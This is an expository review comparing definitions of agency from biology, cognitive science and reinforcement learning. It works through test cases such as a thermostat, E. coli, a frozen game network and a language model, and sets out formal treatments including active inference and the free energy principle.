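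A definition of agency can leave out a system's history and still consider more than its behaviour. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that the best poker player may lose through bad luck, and that a brain's capacity for agency doesn't shrink because the body can't carry out its intentions. These are reasons to examine a system's internal workings and what it would do under other conditions, but not its past. Wong likewise contrasts an observer who studies behaviour, like a field biologist meeting a new species, with one who studies internal structure, like a physiologist. He adds that engineers can build structures with no biological precedent, so what makes something an agent can be a separate question from how agents evolved.

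It seems better to decide first whether a system is an agent and then ask where its goals came from. The origin of the goals can still matter a great deal, for example when assigning blame. Two cars with identical sensors and software may chase a man down a road equally well, but if the owner sent one and the other has a fault that nobody intended, someone is to blame only for the first chase.

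## Why the definitions have not converged

The main definitions of agency agree about only one of the six test cases, the rock. To compare them, one has to pick a version of each:

- *Self-maintenance*: for Barandiaran and colleagues, an agent adjusts its dealings with its environment according to norms set by its own conditions of existence.
- *Internal model*: following Craik, an agent predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses by those predictions.
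- *Reward-maximising learner*: in Butlin's version, an agent's behaviour comes from learning that takes account of how its outputs affect its later inputs.
- *Causal adaptation*: for Kenton and colleagues, an agent would change its policy if its actions had different effects.
- *Best explained by a goal*: for Orseau and colleagues, an agent is a system whose behaviour a goal predicts better than a rule from inputs to outputs does.

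In the table, "stated" marks a verdict that the definition's authors give for that case or a very similar one. The other verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

| Case | Self-maintenance | Internal model | Reward-maximising learner | Causal adaptation | Best explained by a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No (stated) | No (stated) |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No (stated) | Borderline (stated) |
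| *E. coli* | Yes (stated) | No | No | No | Probably not |
| Frozen game-playing network | No | Unclear | Yes (stated) | Generally no (stated) | Yes (stated) |
| Training process | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes (stated) | Borderline |
| Language model with tools | No | Probably | Depends on its training | Yes | Yes |

Orseau and colleagues consider the thermostat borderline because it can be described equally simply as following a rule to start heating when the room is colder than the setting, or as having a goal of keeping the room close to the setting. A falling stone is easier to classify, since the goal of reaching the ground doesn't explain why it falls in a parabola.

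*E. coli* maintains itself, but it doesn't compare possible actions or learn from reward, and it will swim towards a sugar that can't feed it. Barandiaran and colleagues count it as an agent, but point out that it can't sense its own movements through space, only a series of rising and falling concentrations. The goal of reaching more sugar predicts roughly where the cell will end up, but a short rule about when it tumbles probably predicts its individual moves better.

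The definitions differ most on whether the frozen network is an agent. Butlin counts it as one because of how it learned its moves, and Orseau and colleagues do so because its goal is much easier to state than its weights. Kenton and colleagues generally don't count it as an agent because it wouldn't adapt to new rules. Whether it has an internal model depends on how it works inside.

The training process changes the network's policy when the game changes, so it passes the causal test. Some training programs look ahead using the rules of the game and others don't, so it remains open whether the process passes the internal-model test. Explaining the process by a goal is only borderline justified, because the update rule is also a short explanation.

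A language model can often describe what a command will do before running it, which suggests that it has an internal model but doesn't prove that it uses one to choose. Butlin rejects language models trained only to predict the next word as agents, but one that developers have also trained with rewards for completing long tasks should meet his criterion. The language model passes the causal test for changes it can read about or detect, and an observer could predict its commands better from its instructions than from any short rule.

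Only the bacterium counts as an agent under the self-maintenance definition, and it doesn't clearly count as one under any other. But a healthy adult human should count under all five, because she keeps herself alive, imagines the results of her actions, learns from reward, adapts and has goals that help to predict what she does. The definitions differ mainly on systems that have only some of these properties, and engineers keep building more such systems.

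### Different questions

One explanation is that researchers in the three fields are trying to answer different questions. Biologists want to know what sets organisms apart from flames, hearts and machines, so a definition that counted thermostats as agents would be useless to them. Cognitive scientists want to explain flexible behaviour. Reinforcement-learning researchers want to build good learners, and they would have no use for a definition that required metabolism.

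This can't be the whole explanation, because people asking the same question often disagree. The biologists and philosophers Quanta Magazine interviewed disagree even about animals. Mitchell defines agency as the capacity to act in the world for reasons of one's own, and he thinks all living organisms can be causes in their own right. DiFrisco thinks talk of an organism's decisions is just shorthand for the mechanism that determines its behaviour. Yet both would presumably accept the same account of how a hare's nerves and muscles work as it runs from a fox.

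AI research is similarly split. Most members of the teams behind the causal and goal-based definitions worked at DeepMind, and both teams drew on Dennett, yet they disagree about whether the frozen network is an agent. Kenton and colleagues argue that the goal-based definition considers only what a system actually does, so it may count a system as an agent when it is optimal by accident, such as the rock that happens to fit a pipe. They add that comparing the lengths of descriptions doesn't work when a system has very few possible behaviours, because a policy for a single yes-or-no choice is already about as short as it can be.

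Differences in the questions researchers ask can explain why each field began with the definition it did, but not why researchers within a field still disagree. The two teams may be asking slightly different questions, one about what a system would do and the other about how best to describe what it did. But if every disagreement counts as a difference in question, this explanation can never be shown to be wrong.

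### What one field requires and another takes for granted

A second explanation is that each definition omits something that another requires. According to Mossio, the theory of biological autonomy requires that a system's own organisation makes its behaviour possible and that the behaviour helps maintain that organisation. Reinforcement-learning researchers need neither condition, because engineers build the learner and keep it running.

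The definitions also differ on where an agent's goals must come from. Barandiaran and colleagues exclude systems that only pursue goals set from outside, but Foster counts a system as an agent if it keeps context across conversations, adapts to feedback and chooses actions to pursue objectives set by its user. An office assistant built on a language model could meet all of Foster's conditions while pursuing only its user's goals, which would exclude it under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition.

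Foster considers memory essential to agency, but in Russell and Norvig's textbook it is optional. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) describes the simplest of their five kinds of agent, the "simple reflex agent", which applies fixed rules to whatever it perceives at that moment. At the other extreme, the paper cites Michael Levin's argument that memories themselves can count as agents.

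*A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) makes the broadest comparison, covering behavioural economics, evolutionary theory, developmental biology, AI and robotics, control theory, and cognitive science. Hallgren lists ten features and judges which ones each field needs for its predictions. Only two, being goal-directed and having limited computing power, are necessary in all six. Learning is necessary in every field except control theory, and memory is necessary in four. Only cognitive science needs theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe and want.

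Hallgren calls the table illustrative, and even where fields seem to agree in it, the same term can refer to different things. The goal in evolutionary theory is fitness, which no individual has to be trying to achieve. Developmental biology and cognitive science both require memory, but in developmental biology this includes chemical marks that preserve a cell's identity when it divides, while in cognitive science it includes recollections of past events.

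This explanation accounts for much of the disagreement in the table of verdicts. People could agree that the frozen network learned from reward, no longer adapts and doesn't maintain itself, and disagree only about which of these facts matters for agency. If that were the only difficulty, they could list the facts and stop using the word "agency". But sometimes they can't agree on the facts either. Whether the thermostat adapts depends on whether its designers count as part of it, which can't be determined by examining the thermostat.

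### Choices that the system does not dictate

Abel and colleagues argue that this problem affects every part of agency. In their view, one can measure a system's agency only relative to a *reference frame*, a set of four commitments made before measuring.

*Boundary.* Most agents have several plausible boundaries, and Jiang showed that moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal. This is arguably unsurprising, because choosing a boundary is just choosing which system to discuss. Abel and colleagues accept that boundaries may be special in this way, but their argument also rests on the other three.

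*Source of action.* A bird flapping its wings is the source of its own movement. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, it seems better to attribute the action to the ball and its operator than to describe falling over as something the wall does. The method of Kenton and colleagues can make this distinction, but its answer depends on which variables the model includes. Abel and colleagues conclude that two plausible sets of variables sometimes give different answers about whether there is an agent, whereas Kenton and colleagues say only that the level of detail may have this effect.

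Any behaviour is consistent with some reward function, so an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.

*Adaptivity.* Here they draw on the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the useful question is what it is adaptive to. Zadeh's definition needs a set $\Gamma$ of circumstances and a set $W$ of acceptable results. If $P(\gamma)$ is how the system performs in circumstances $\gamma$, the system is adaptive with respect to $\Gamma$ and $W$ when

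$$P(\gamma) \in W \quad \text{for every } \gamma \in \Gamma$$

A thermostat with a small heater may keep a room within a degree of 20 °C when the outdoor temperature is between −5 and 15 °C. It is adaptive if $\Gamma$ contains only those conditions, but not if $\Gamma$ also includes nights at −30 °C. A rock is adaptive too if $W$ includes everything that could happen to it. Whether a system counts as adaptive also depends on whether it must change its rule or only its output.

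For a given boundary, they treat agency as the combination of the other three conditions. Write $b$ for the boundary, $v$ for the causal variables, $g$ for the standard for goals and $c$ for the changes that count as adaptation. A system $s$ is then an agent relative to the frame $f = (b, v, g, c)$ when

$$A(s \mid f) = \text{Source}(s \mid b, v) \ \text{and}\ \text{Goal}(s \mid b, g) \ \text{and}\ \text{Adaptive}(s \mid b, c)$$

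Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, for later work. The proof would have to rule out the possibility that each condition depends on the frame but the verdict on agency does not. If an observer can make the four choices independently, and each condition can be met or unmet depending on the choice, then a system can count as an agent in some frames and not in others. But the choices may constrain one another. For example, every boundary that makes a system the source of its actions might also leave it without a meaningful goal, so it would not count as an agent in any frame. The paper's supporting claims also cover only "nearly all" or "many" systems, while its conclusion covers every system.

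Barandiaran and colleagues offer the most direct alternative, which is to derive the boundary and the norm from the system itself. They use a form of organisational closure, in which the agent is a network of mutually dependent processes and whatever affects the network without depending on it belongs to the environment. This excludes many implausible boundaries, such as one through the middle of a bacterium, but someone still has to decide which processes to look for and over what period. The definition allows the processes to be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits, and it allows several networks to share the same material. A smoker's metabolism and her smoking habit might both qualify, in which case choosing a frame would mean choosing which of several real networks to study.

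According to *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026), Simon McGregor objected in 2016 that this definition is hard to put into mathematics. He proposed interpreting systems from outside, using the intentional stance, and many formal definitions have since taken that approach. Definitions that rely on an observer have been easier to formalise, but they leave the observer more choices, and according to the paper, their results may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes.

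### Does relative mean arbitrary?

A quantity can be relative without being arbitrary, although Abel and colleagues call the commitments in a frame arbitrary. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Anyone can measure either figure, and adding or subtracting 30 converts one into the other.

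Some judgements about agency already work like this. Once people agree on $\Gamma$ and $W$, a thermometer will show whether the thermostat is adaptive. People who agree on the possible goals and devices will get the same probability from the method of Orseau and colleagues. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines its measures relative to five explicit choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It denies that this dependence is an arbitrary observer effect and compares systems only when those choices match.

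The comparison with velocity fails in two ways. Physicists can convert a velocity from any frame to any other, but nobody has a general rule for converting a verdict about agency. Knowing that a thermostat fails the causal test when the model leaves out its designers doesn't tell you whether it passes when the model includes them. Physicists also treat all steadily moving frames as equally good, whereas some frames for agency are clearly worse than others. A model of the mouse experiment that includes the mouse's choice but neither its position nor the cheese will contain no agent, but that is a poor reason to doubt that the mouse is seeking the cheese.

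Kenton and colleagues' advice rules out many bad frames. They advise modellers to choose variables that they care about and know how to measure and change, and to make sure that no value of one variable makes a value of another impossible. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could also help select frames, though they consider it unclear which selection principles are defensible. If one is, the choice of frame won't be entirely arbitrary.

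Frame-dependence explains some of the disagreements in the table of verdicts, such as why the thermostat fails the causal definition on its own but meets it when considered together with its designers. It explains less about the frozen network, because the causal and goal-based definitions still give different verdicts even if everyone draws the boundary around the weights, takes the board as input and the move as output, and considers the same games.

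Abel and colleagues could reply that the two definitions use different standards for goals and adaptation, and that these standards are also parts of a frame. But then choosing a frame includes choosing much of the definition, and the claim that agency depends on the frame comes close to the safer but less interesting claim that it depends on what one means by agency.

### Is one definition necessary?

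The definitions may not need to converge. Okasha argues that the best concept of an agent depends on what it is used for. Some biologists call organisms agents to say what makes them distinctive. The AI concept comes closest to serving that purpose, though it leaves out autonomy. Other biologists treat organisms as if they were agents to understand behaviour that evolved. They might say that a female rat kills a malformed pup because she knows it won't survive and doesn't want to waste resources on it. A concept based on beliefs and desires works well for that purpose, even if the rat has no such thoughts. The first use would still apply to an organism made in a laboratory, whereas the second assumes that natural selection shaped the behaviour.

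Researchers commonly choose a concept of agency to suit their purpose. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* adopts a definition based on utility because it assesses quantum theories of mind and free will, which try to explain utility-based decision-making. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) is more sceptical and suggests that "agent" may often be a convenient way for people to interpret systems rather than a concept science needs to understand intelligence. DiFrisco and Gawne make a similar case against the concept in biology.

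Hallgren gives the fullest defence of having many concepts. He treats each field's idea of an agent as a way of compressing behaviour, chosen for the predictions that field wants to make. A good compression keeps this total small:

$$L(\text{model}) + L(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{model})$$

The first term is the length of the model, and the second is the length of whatever the model fails to predict. The best model depends on which behaviour one records. The model "it goes for the food" is enough to predict where an animal will be tomorrow, but predicting the tension in each of its muscles takes a much longer model.

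Hallgren's main example is *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould. It is a single cell without a brain, but in a maze with food at both ends it sends tubes down every path, withdraws from the dead ends and keeps the shortest route. If researchers cut that route, it finds the next best. Hallgren describes how four kinds of scientist would respond:

| Scientist | Verdict on the slime mould | Prediction |
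|---|---|---|
| Control theorist | A minimal agent that corrects errors by feedback | It recovers from familiar disturbances but doesn't learn from one trial to the next |
| Cognitive scientist | Probably not an agent, since it has no working memory and doesn't represent goals | It doesn't improve with experience or carry anything over to a new maze |
| Developmental biologist | Clearly goal-directed, with regions that act as smaller agents | It adapts to new problems in ways that simple feedback wouldn't |
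| Computer scientist | An optimisation process without true agency | Its performance falls predictably as the maze gets more complex |

For the control theorist, he offers an equation. If $\rho_i$ is the density of the mould in tube segment $i$, $\rho_i^*$ is a set point related to the available food, and $N(i)$ is the set of neighbouring segments, then

$$\frac{d\rho_i}{dt} = \alpha(\rho_i^* - \rho_i) + \beta \sum_{j \in N(i)} (\rho_j - \rho_i)$$

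The first term pulls each segment towards its set point, and the second spreads material between neighbours. The equation alone doesn't predict rapid convergence to the best path, although Hallgren writes that the model does. If every segment has the same set point, the density ends up equal everywhere, including in the dead ends. If the set points are high only near food, the density fades with distance, so a dead end beside the food can stay thicker than the middle of the best route. Models that do find short paths usually add a rule that tubes carrying more flow grow thicker. A good compression has to predict the behaviour, and this one doesn't account for the slime mould's best-known ability, finding short paths.

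The verdicts are also Hallgren's reconstructions, and they overstate how much researchers within each field agree. For example, Barandiaran and colleagues wrote for cognitive scientists and roboticists, and they accept even a bacterium as an agent.

A more basic problem is that some of the four predictions about the same organism conflict, so they can't all be true, even if the concepts behind them can coexist. Hallgren concludes that different predictions hold in different contexts and that none of the frameworks is simply wrong, but whether a slime mould can learn doesn't depend on which framework a researcher uses. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine to reach food. The moulds hesitated at first, but over several days they came to cross almost as readily as moulds with a clean bridge, and those used to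 one substance still avoided the other. This is habituation, which is much simpler than working out a better route, but it still counts against a flat prediction that slime moulds don't learn from experience.

Having several definitions of agency causes little confusion while the fields study different things. An economist modelling bidders at an auction and a biologist modelling a cell membrane can use different definitions without conflict. The confusion grows when the fields study the same system, as they now do with language models. An engineer who shows that a language model changes its commands when their effects change may report that it is an agent. A biologist could take this to mean that the model has a stake in its own survival, which the experiment didn't test. Someone else may cite the model's lack of metabolism as evidence that it can't pursue a goal against resistance, but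 the lack of one doesn't imply the other.

Specifying which concept of agency is meant each time would prevent some of these mistakes, but it wouldn't establish when evidence for one kind of agency is also evidence for another. Learning, planning and self-maintenance usually occur together in animals, so finding one is a good reason to expect the others. Engineers can build any of them separately in machines, so an inference that works for a rat may fail for a program.

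## What a single definition would have to capture

To compare a cell, a rat and a program on equal terms, researchers would need one definition of agency that applies to all three. The failures of the existing definitions show what it would have to do:

- *Exclude something.* López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. A definition that asks only for stability counts all four as agents.
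- *Find a boundary, or justify the choice of one.* Gravity holds a planetary system together, but Barandiaran and colleagues note that it takes an observer's convention to decide what belongs to it.
- *Admit degrees.* Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, places a thermostat, a chess engine and a person on one scale of agency and asks what increases along it. A yes-or-no definition can't answer.
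- *Allow mistakes and limited rationality.* Levine also imagines a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map labels a highway as the delivery address. It is still pursuing a delivery, so a definition that requires true beliefs or perfect calculation would miss it.
- *Infer goals without presupposing them.* A Markov decision process includes a reward that somebody has already written down, so it can't reveal what a bacterium is after.
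- *Apply to cells and software alike.* Organisational closure excludes ordinary software. Evaluators who rate AI systems by the length of task they can complete have the opposite problem, because a bacterium doesn't get a score.
- *Settle whether a goal's origin matters.* Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a homing torpedo as purposeful whoever built it, while Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a norm of its own. A definition that leaves this open gives no verdict on the torpedo.
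- *Be checkable from data.* Behaviour is the easiest data to collect, but *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* warns that it can easily mislead people about what is happening inside a system.

### Requirements that conflict

A definition of agency that requires self-maintenance cannot cover every substrate, because it excludes a program that can work on a problem for hours. But self-maintenance gives a cell a boundary with its environment, a norm for judging whether its activity succeeds, and an origin for that norm. A definition that drops the requirement needs another source for each.

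If a definition allows agents to make mistakes, it is harder for it to exclude systems that aren't agents. Suppose a system can move in four directions and one of them leads to its goal. If the definition requires an agent to choose the right direction only one time in four, a system that moves at random qualifies.

If the definition depends on a system's origin, it is also harder to check whether the system is an agent, because no test of the networks themselves can distinguish a trained network from an identical one produced by chance. Training records would show the difference, but only for systems that have them.

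Inferring goals from behaviour alone requires a list of plausible goals to start from, which presupposes part of the answer.

Better experiments could ease some of these conflicts, for example by locating a goal inside a system instead of inferring it from results. Whether software that doesn't maintain itself should count as an agent, however, depends on what people want the definition for, so no experiment will settle it.

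### Utility maximisers and active predictors

Levine compares two mathematical starting points, the agent as *utility maximiser*, from economics, and the agent as *active predictor*, from theoretical neuroscience. They share most of their ingredients. At each step $t$ the world is in a hidden state $z_t$, and the agent receives an observation $x_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The agent's world-model contains the probability $p(x \mid z)$ of each observation in each state and the probability $T(z' \mid z, a)$ of each next state. Given a policy $\pi$, the model assigns a probability to every course of events $\tau$ by multiplying the probabilities of what happens at each step:

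$$Q_\pi(\tau) = p(z_1)\; p(x_1 \mid z_1)\; \pi(a_1 \mid h_1)\; T(z_2 \mid z_1, a_1)\; p(x_2 \mid z_2)\; \pi(a_2 \mid h_2) \cdots$$

where $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done up to that point. A utility maximiser updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the policy with the highest expected utility:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim Q_\pi}[u(\tau)]$$

One reason to expect agents to maximise utility is that inconsistent preferences cost money. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea will pay a little for each swap, and end up with her original drink and less money. Competition may eliminate agents with such preferences. But a perfect utility maximiser needs unlimited computing power, because it has to consider every hidden state and an enormous number of possible futures.

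The active predictor economises by choosing its belief $q$ from a limited set. It picks the one with the lowest *variational free energy*:

$$F(q, x) = \sum_z q(z) \ln\frac{q(z)}{p(x,z)} = \text{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \ln p(x)$$

Here $p(x,z)$ is the joint probability that the agent's model gave in advance to the observation $x$ and the hidden state $z$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far $q$ is from the belief that Bayes' rule prescribes, and is zero if they match. The last term, $-\ln p(x)$, is called *surprise*, and is larger for less probable observations. Changing $q$ doesn't change the surprise, so it can lower $F$ only by bringing $q$ closer to the Bayesian answer. The agent can do this without calculating $p(x)$, which would require summing $p(x,z)$ over every hidden state.

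Suppose cheese is equally likely to be on a mouse's left or right, and its sense of smell picks the correct side 80 per cent of the time. It smells cheese on the left. In advance, this smell had a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 together with cheese on the left, and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 together with cheese on the right. If the mouse still considers both sides equally likely,

$$F = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.4} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} = 0.92$$

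If it becomes 80 per cent confident in the left, $F$ falls to 0.69. That is the minimum, because the belief now agrees with Bayes' rule and only the surprise, $-\ln 0.5$, remains.

### From predicting to acting

*Active inference* extends this method to the choice of actions. Preferences take the form of a probability distribution $g$ over observations, as if the agent expected to observe what it wants. In Levine's example, a creature whose distribution gives nearly all its weight to a body temperature of 37 °C finds cold surprising and puts on a coat. The agent prefers policies with a low *expected free energy*:

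$$\mathcal{F}(\pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln g(x_t)\big] - \sum_t I(z_t; x_t)$$

The first sum measures how surprising the results would be if the preferences were predictions. The second is the mutual information between hidden states and observations, which measures how much the agent expects to learn about those states.

van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, work through a standard example, a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward and the other a penalty, the agent doesn't know which is which, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows where the reward is. The preferences for reward, neither and penalty are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1, or probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. In a simplified version with completely reliable outcomes and an agent that looks one move ahead, the scores are as follows, leaving out constants that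 are the same for every move:

| Move | Surprise relative to preferences | Information gained | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the centre | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Enter either arm | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Go to the cue | 1.10 | 0.69 | 0.41 |

The cue has the best score, although it brings no reward. In van Oostrum and colleagues' version of the theory, the agent chooses at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{-\mathcal{F}}$, so it would go to the cue 31 per cent of the time. Once the agent has read the cue, it has nothing left to learn, and the arm with the reward scores best, at 0.69.

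A utility maximiser can have the same preferences if its utility is

$$u(\tau) = \sum_t \ln g(x_t)$$

A utility maximiser that looks only one move ahead has no reason to prefer the cue to the centre, since neither brings a reward. If it plans two moves ahead, it goes to the cue, as the active predictor does, because reading the cue will let it choose the correct arm. The total utility is then −1.79, compared with −2.20 for staying in the centre for both moves. Levine says that the utility maximiser values information for what it can do with it, while the active predictor values information directly, as a substitute for planning that takes less computation.

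The substitute isn't perfect. Suppose the cue instead reveals the colour of a lamp in another building, and the agent's model includes that lamp. The active predictor still gives the trip a score of 0.41 and chooses to learn the colour rather than try an arm, although a utility maximiser would assign that information no value. This curiosity is wasteful in a simple maze, but it might help animals like Tolman's rats, which don't yet know what will be useful.

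The two views also differ in which goals they can express. Levine's utility function can depend on hidden states, whereas the goal distribution covers only observations. The utility function therefore more easily describes a mother who wants her child to be safe, and not just to hear that the child is safe.

Neither view provides a way to identify agents. Both start with a system whose boundary is known and whose goal is supplied, either as a utility function or as a distribution that van Oostrum and colleagues "assume is given to the agent".

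### The free energy principle

Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is an attempt to derive such descriptions from physics. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) notes that the principle is separable from active inference, although people usually conflate the two. Active inference models how an agent chooses, while the principle is about anything that persists.

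Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, reverse a common question in biology. Instead of asking what things must do in order to exist, they ask what things must do if they exist. They describe the world as states $x$ that change through a regular flow $f(x)$ plus random fluctuations. If a system keeps returning to the same range of states, its flow must counteract the fluctuations. In the simplest case,

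$$f(x) = Q\,\nabla \Im(x) - \Gamma\,\nabla \Im(x), \qquad \Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the long-run probability of state $x$ and $\Im(x)$ is its surprise. The part with $\Gamma$, which reflects the strength of the fluctuations, pushes the system towards less surprising states. The part with $Q$ moves it around among equally surprising ones.

When a marble sits in a bowl of syrup on a shaking table, the shaking scatters it and gravity brings it back, so it is usually near the bottom. A position near the rim is improbable, and therefore surprising, and the marble tends to move to a less surprising one. Friston and colleagues show that if a system behaves this way and a Markov blanket separates its inside from its outside, one can interpret the inside as holding beliefs about the outside.

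In active inference, the states a system typically occupies serve as both its expectations and its preferences. This works well for body temperature, but less well for goals that differ from the system's usual state. An athlete may spend years trying to win a medal she never wins, and a patient with chronic pain is usually in a state she would like to leave. The theory can describe both cases with a suitable choice of $g$, but somebody then has to specify $g$ because it no longer follows from what typically happens.

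A related objection is the "dark room" problem. An agent that only wanted its predictions to come true would find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Levine gives the goal distribution and the information term as the standard answers, which again makes much of the explanation depend on the choice of $g$.

Critics most often object that the principle covers too much. López-Díaz and Gershenson write that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have steady-state descriptions of this kind. The principle therefore can't identify which of them produce their own boundaries or depend on their own activity to survive.

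Defenders of the free energy principle mostly accept that it is broad and deny that this is a fault. Friston and colleagues call it "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which applies to every thrown ball but doesn't explain how to throw one. They say the principle can't be falsified, because it is mathematics, but a model of a specific system can be. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) also defends the principle as a formal modelling tool, and rejects the accusation that its users mistake features of a model for features of the world. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) goes further, attributing a weak kind of "monitoring" even to rocks and holding that there is no useful line between real cognition and dynamics that only look cognitive.

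Another reply is to draw distinctions within the theory. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022) separates inert things from active ones, and identifies a "strange" kind of thing whose active states don't directly influence its internal states. Such a thing has to infer its own actions from their effects, so it looks as if it plans and seeks information. This condition is meant to exclude some things, but it seems easy to meet, since even a thermostat's heater affects its switch only by warming the room.

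Other critics have argued that the mathematics applies to too few systems. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel largely agrees with Aguilera and colleagues that the usual version of the principle, based on probabilities of states, is unsuitable for certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths will work better.

The comparison with least action is a good defence of the principle as physics. But it also implies that the principle doesn't define agency, just as least action describes how a ball moves without defining what a ball is.

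### A formal model of self-determination

In *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (January 2026), Yoshiyuki Ohmura, Earnest Kota Carr and Yasuo Kuniyoshi of the University of Tokyo start from the opposite end, with human choice. They distinguish four levels of agency:

1. *Goal-directedness*, as in a torpedo that homes in on a ship.
2. *Goal-switching*, as in an animal that stops feeding and flees.
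3. *Goal-generating*, as in a person who decides to take up the violin.
4. *Agent-determinism*, in which laws at the level of the agent itself help to determine what it does.

The examples are not theirs. They think most approaches based on the intentional stance begin at the first level and work upwards, while philosophers who discuss moral responsibility usually assume the fourth. They use their model to try to show that the fourth level can exist without breaking the laws of physics.

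The difficulty is that an agent's beliefs and desires depend on its neurons. Write $x$ for the physical state and $X = b(x)$ for a higher-level property that depends on it. Any law that mentions $X$ can be rewritten by putting $b(x)$ in its place, so $X$ seems to do no work of its own. Ohmura and colleagues therefore add something that they say $x$ does not determine, a list of symbols $c$ that specifies an equation for the higher-level functions to satisfy. The system has two laws:

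$$(x, v, d)_{t+1} = p\big(x_t, v_t, \varepsilon(c_t)(d_t)\big), \qquad (c, w)_{T+1} = P(c_T, w_T)$$

Here $v$, $w$ and $d$ are other variables, with $d$ an input to the functions, and the error $\varepsilon$ is how far the functions are from satisfying the equation. The first law adjusts the physical state to reduce the error. The second law changes the equation, and Ohmura and colleagues identify it with the "I" that initiates an action.

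For example, let $X(d) = 2d + x$ and $Y(d) = 3d + y$, and let the equation require that applying $Y$ and then $X$ gives the same result as applying $X$ and then $Y$. The difference between the two results is $y - 2x$. With $x = 1$ and $y = 4$, the error is 2, and the system can remove it by lowering $y$ to 2, after which the system stays still. If the second law then replaces the equation with $X(1) = Y(1)$, the two sides are 3 and 5, so the new equation makes the system move again although $x$ and $y$ had not changed.

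Ohmura and colleagues argue that this meets all three of Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions. The "I" gives the system its individuality, its one-way influence on the equation gives the asymmetry, and feedback towards a goal gives the normativity. They also object that as-if approaches predict a system's behaviour without revealing the mechanism that causes it.

But the model seems too broad. A laptop could run the example above with a timer that switches the equation every hour. It would satisfy both laws, though few people would say it had decided anything. The laptop can't determine "meaningful" goals for itself, and Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet explain how a system would do so.

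The second law may also not be independent. Any physical machine has to store the symbols somewhere. If the description of the physical state includes that storage, a single law covers the whole system, and the rewriting argument applies again. The number of laws then depends on which variables count as the physical state, much as whether a system counts as an agent under other definitions depends on the boundary.

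The model would also be difficult to test. Ohmura and colleagues say that ordinary causal experiments don't work between levels, and that it is unclear how to intervene on the symbols in a real brain.

### How the candidates compare

Most of the verdicts below are inferences from the definitions, not statements by their authors.

| Requirement | Self-maintenance | Causal adaptation | Best explained by a goal | Free energy principle | Self-determining agency |
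|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes something | Yes | Yes | Yes, given a sensible list of goals | Very little | Less than intended |
| Boundary | Derives it from mutual dependence | Modeller chooses | Observer chooses | Many blankets qualify | Assumes one |
| Degrees | Not in the basic version | No | Only a probability of being an agent | Several kinds of thing | Four levels, but a model only of the highest |
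| Mistakes | Struggles with failures that don't kill | Not in its main theorem | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Goals | Staying in existence | Finds them among the chosen variables | Chooses from a list | Typical states | Gap acknowledged |
| Cells and software | Cells | Mostly systems that learn or are easy to rerun | Both | Both | Unclear for cells |
| Origin of goals | Must be internal | May include the designer's contribution | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Must be internal |
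| Checkable | Partly | Yes, by experiment | Yes, from behaviour | Only for specific models | Not yet |

The definitions that are easiest to check leave the observer to choose the boundary between an agent and its surroundings, and the one that derives this boundary excludes ordinary software. Semantic information, which measures how much a system's survival depends on what it registers about its surroundings, does well at capturing degrees of agency and excluding non-agents. But it also requires someone to choose the boundary, and it gives most software a score of about zero.

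Requiring an agent to pass every test would exclude both the bacterium and the chess program. Reporting the result of each test separately loses less information. Henry Potter, who has worked with Kevin Mitchell on agency, told Quanta Magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to develop empirical indicators for its different dimensions.

### Joining biology and reinforcement learning

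López-Díaz and Gershenson distinguish four such dimensions. *Autonomy* means that a system regenerates the constraints that make it up, and *goal-directedness* means that its activity tends to keep it viable. *Agency* begins when a system adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. *Open-endedness* is a system's ability to change the range of futures open to it, for example by developing new ways to sense or act. López-Díaz and Gershenson derive weaker kinds of organisation by deleting relations from a diagram of a self-constructing cell, and find that not all of these kinds can be ranked against each other. A system may therefore have more of one property and less of another. The theory is mainly about organisms, though, and López-Díaz and Gershenson call their list of measurable signs provisional.

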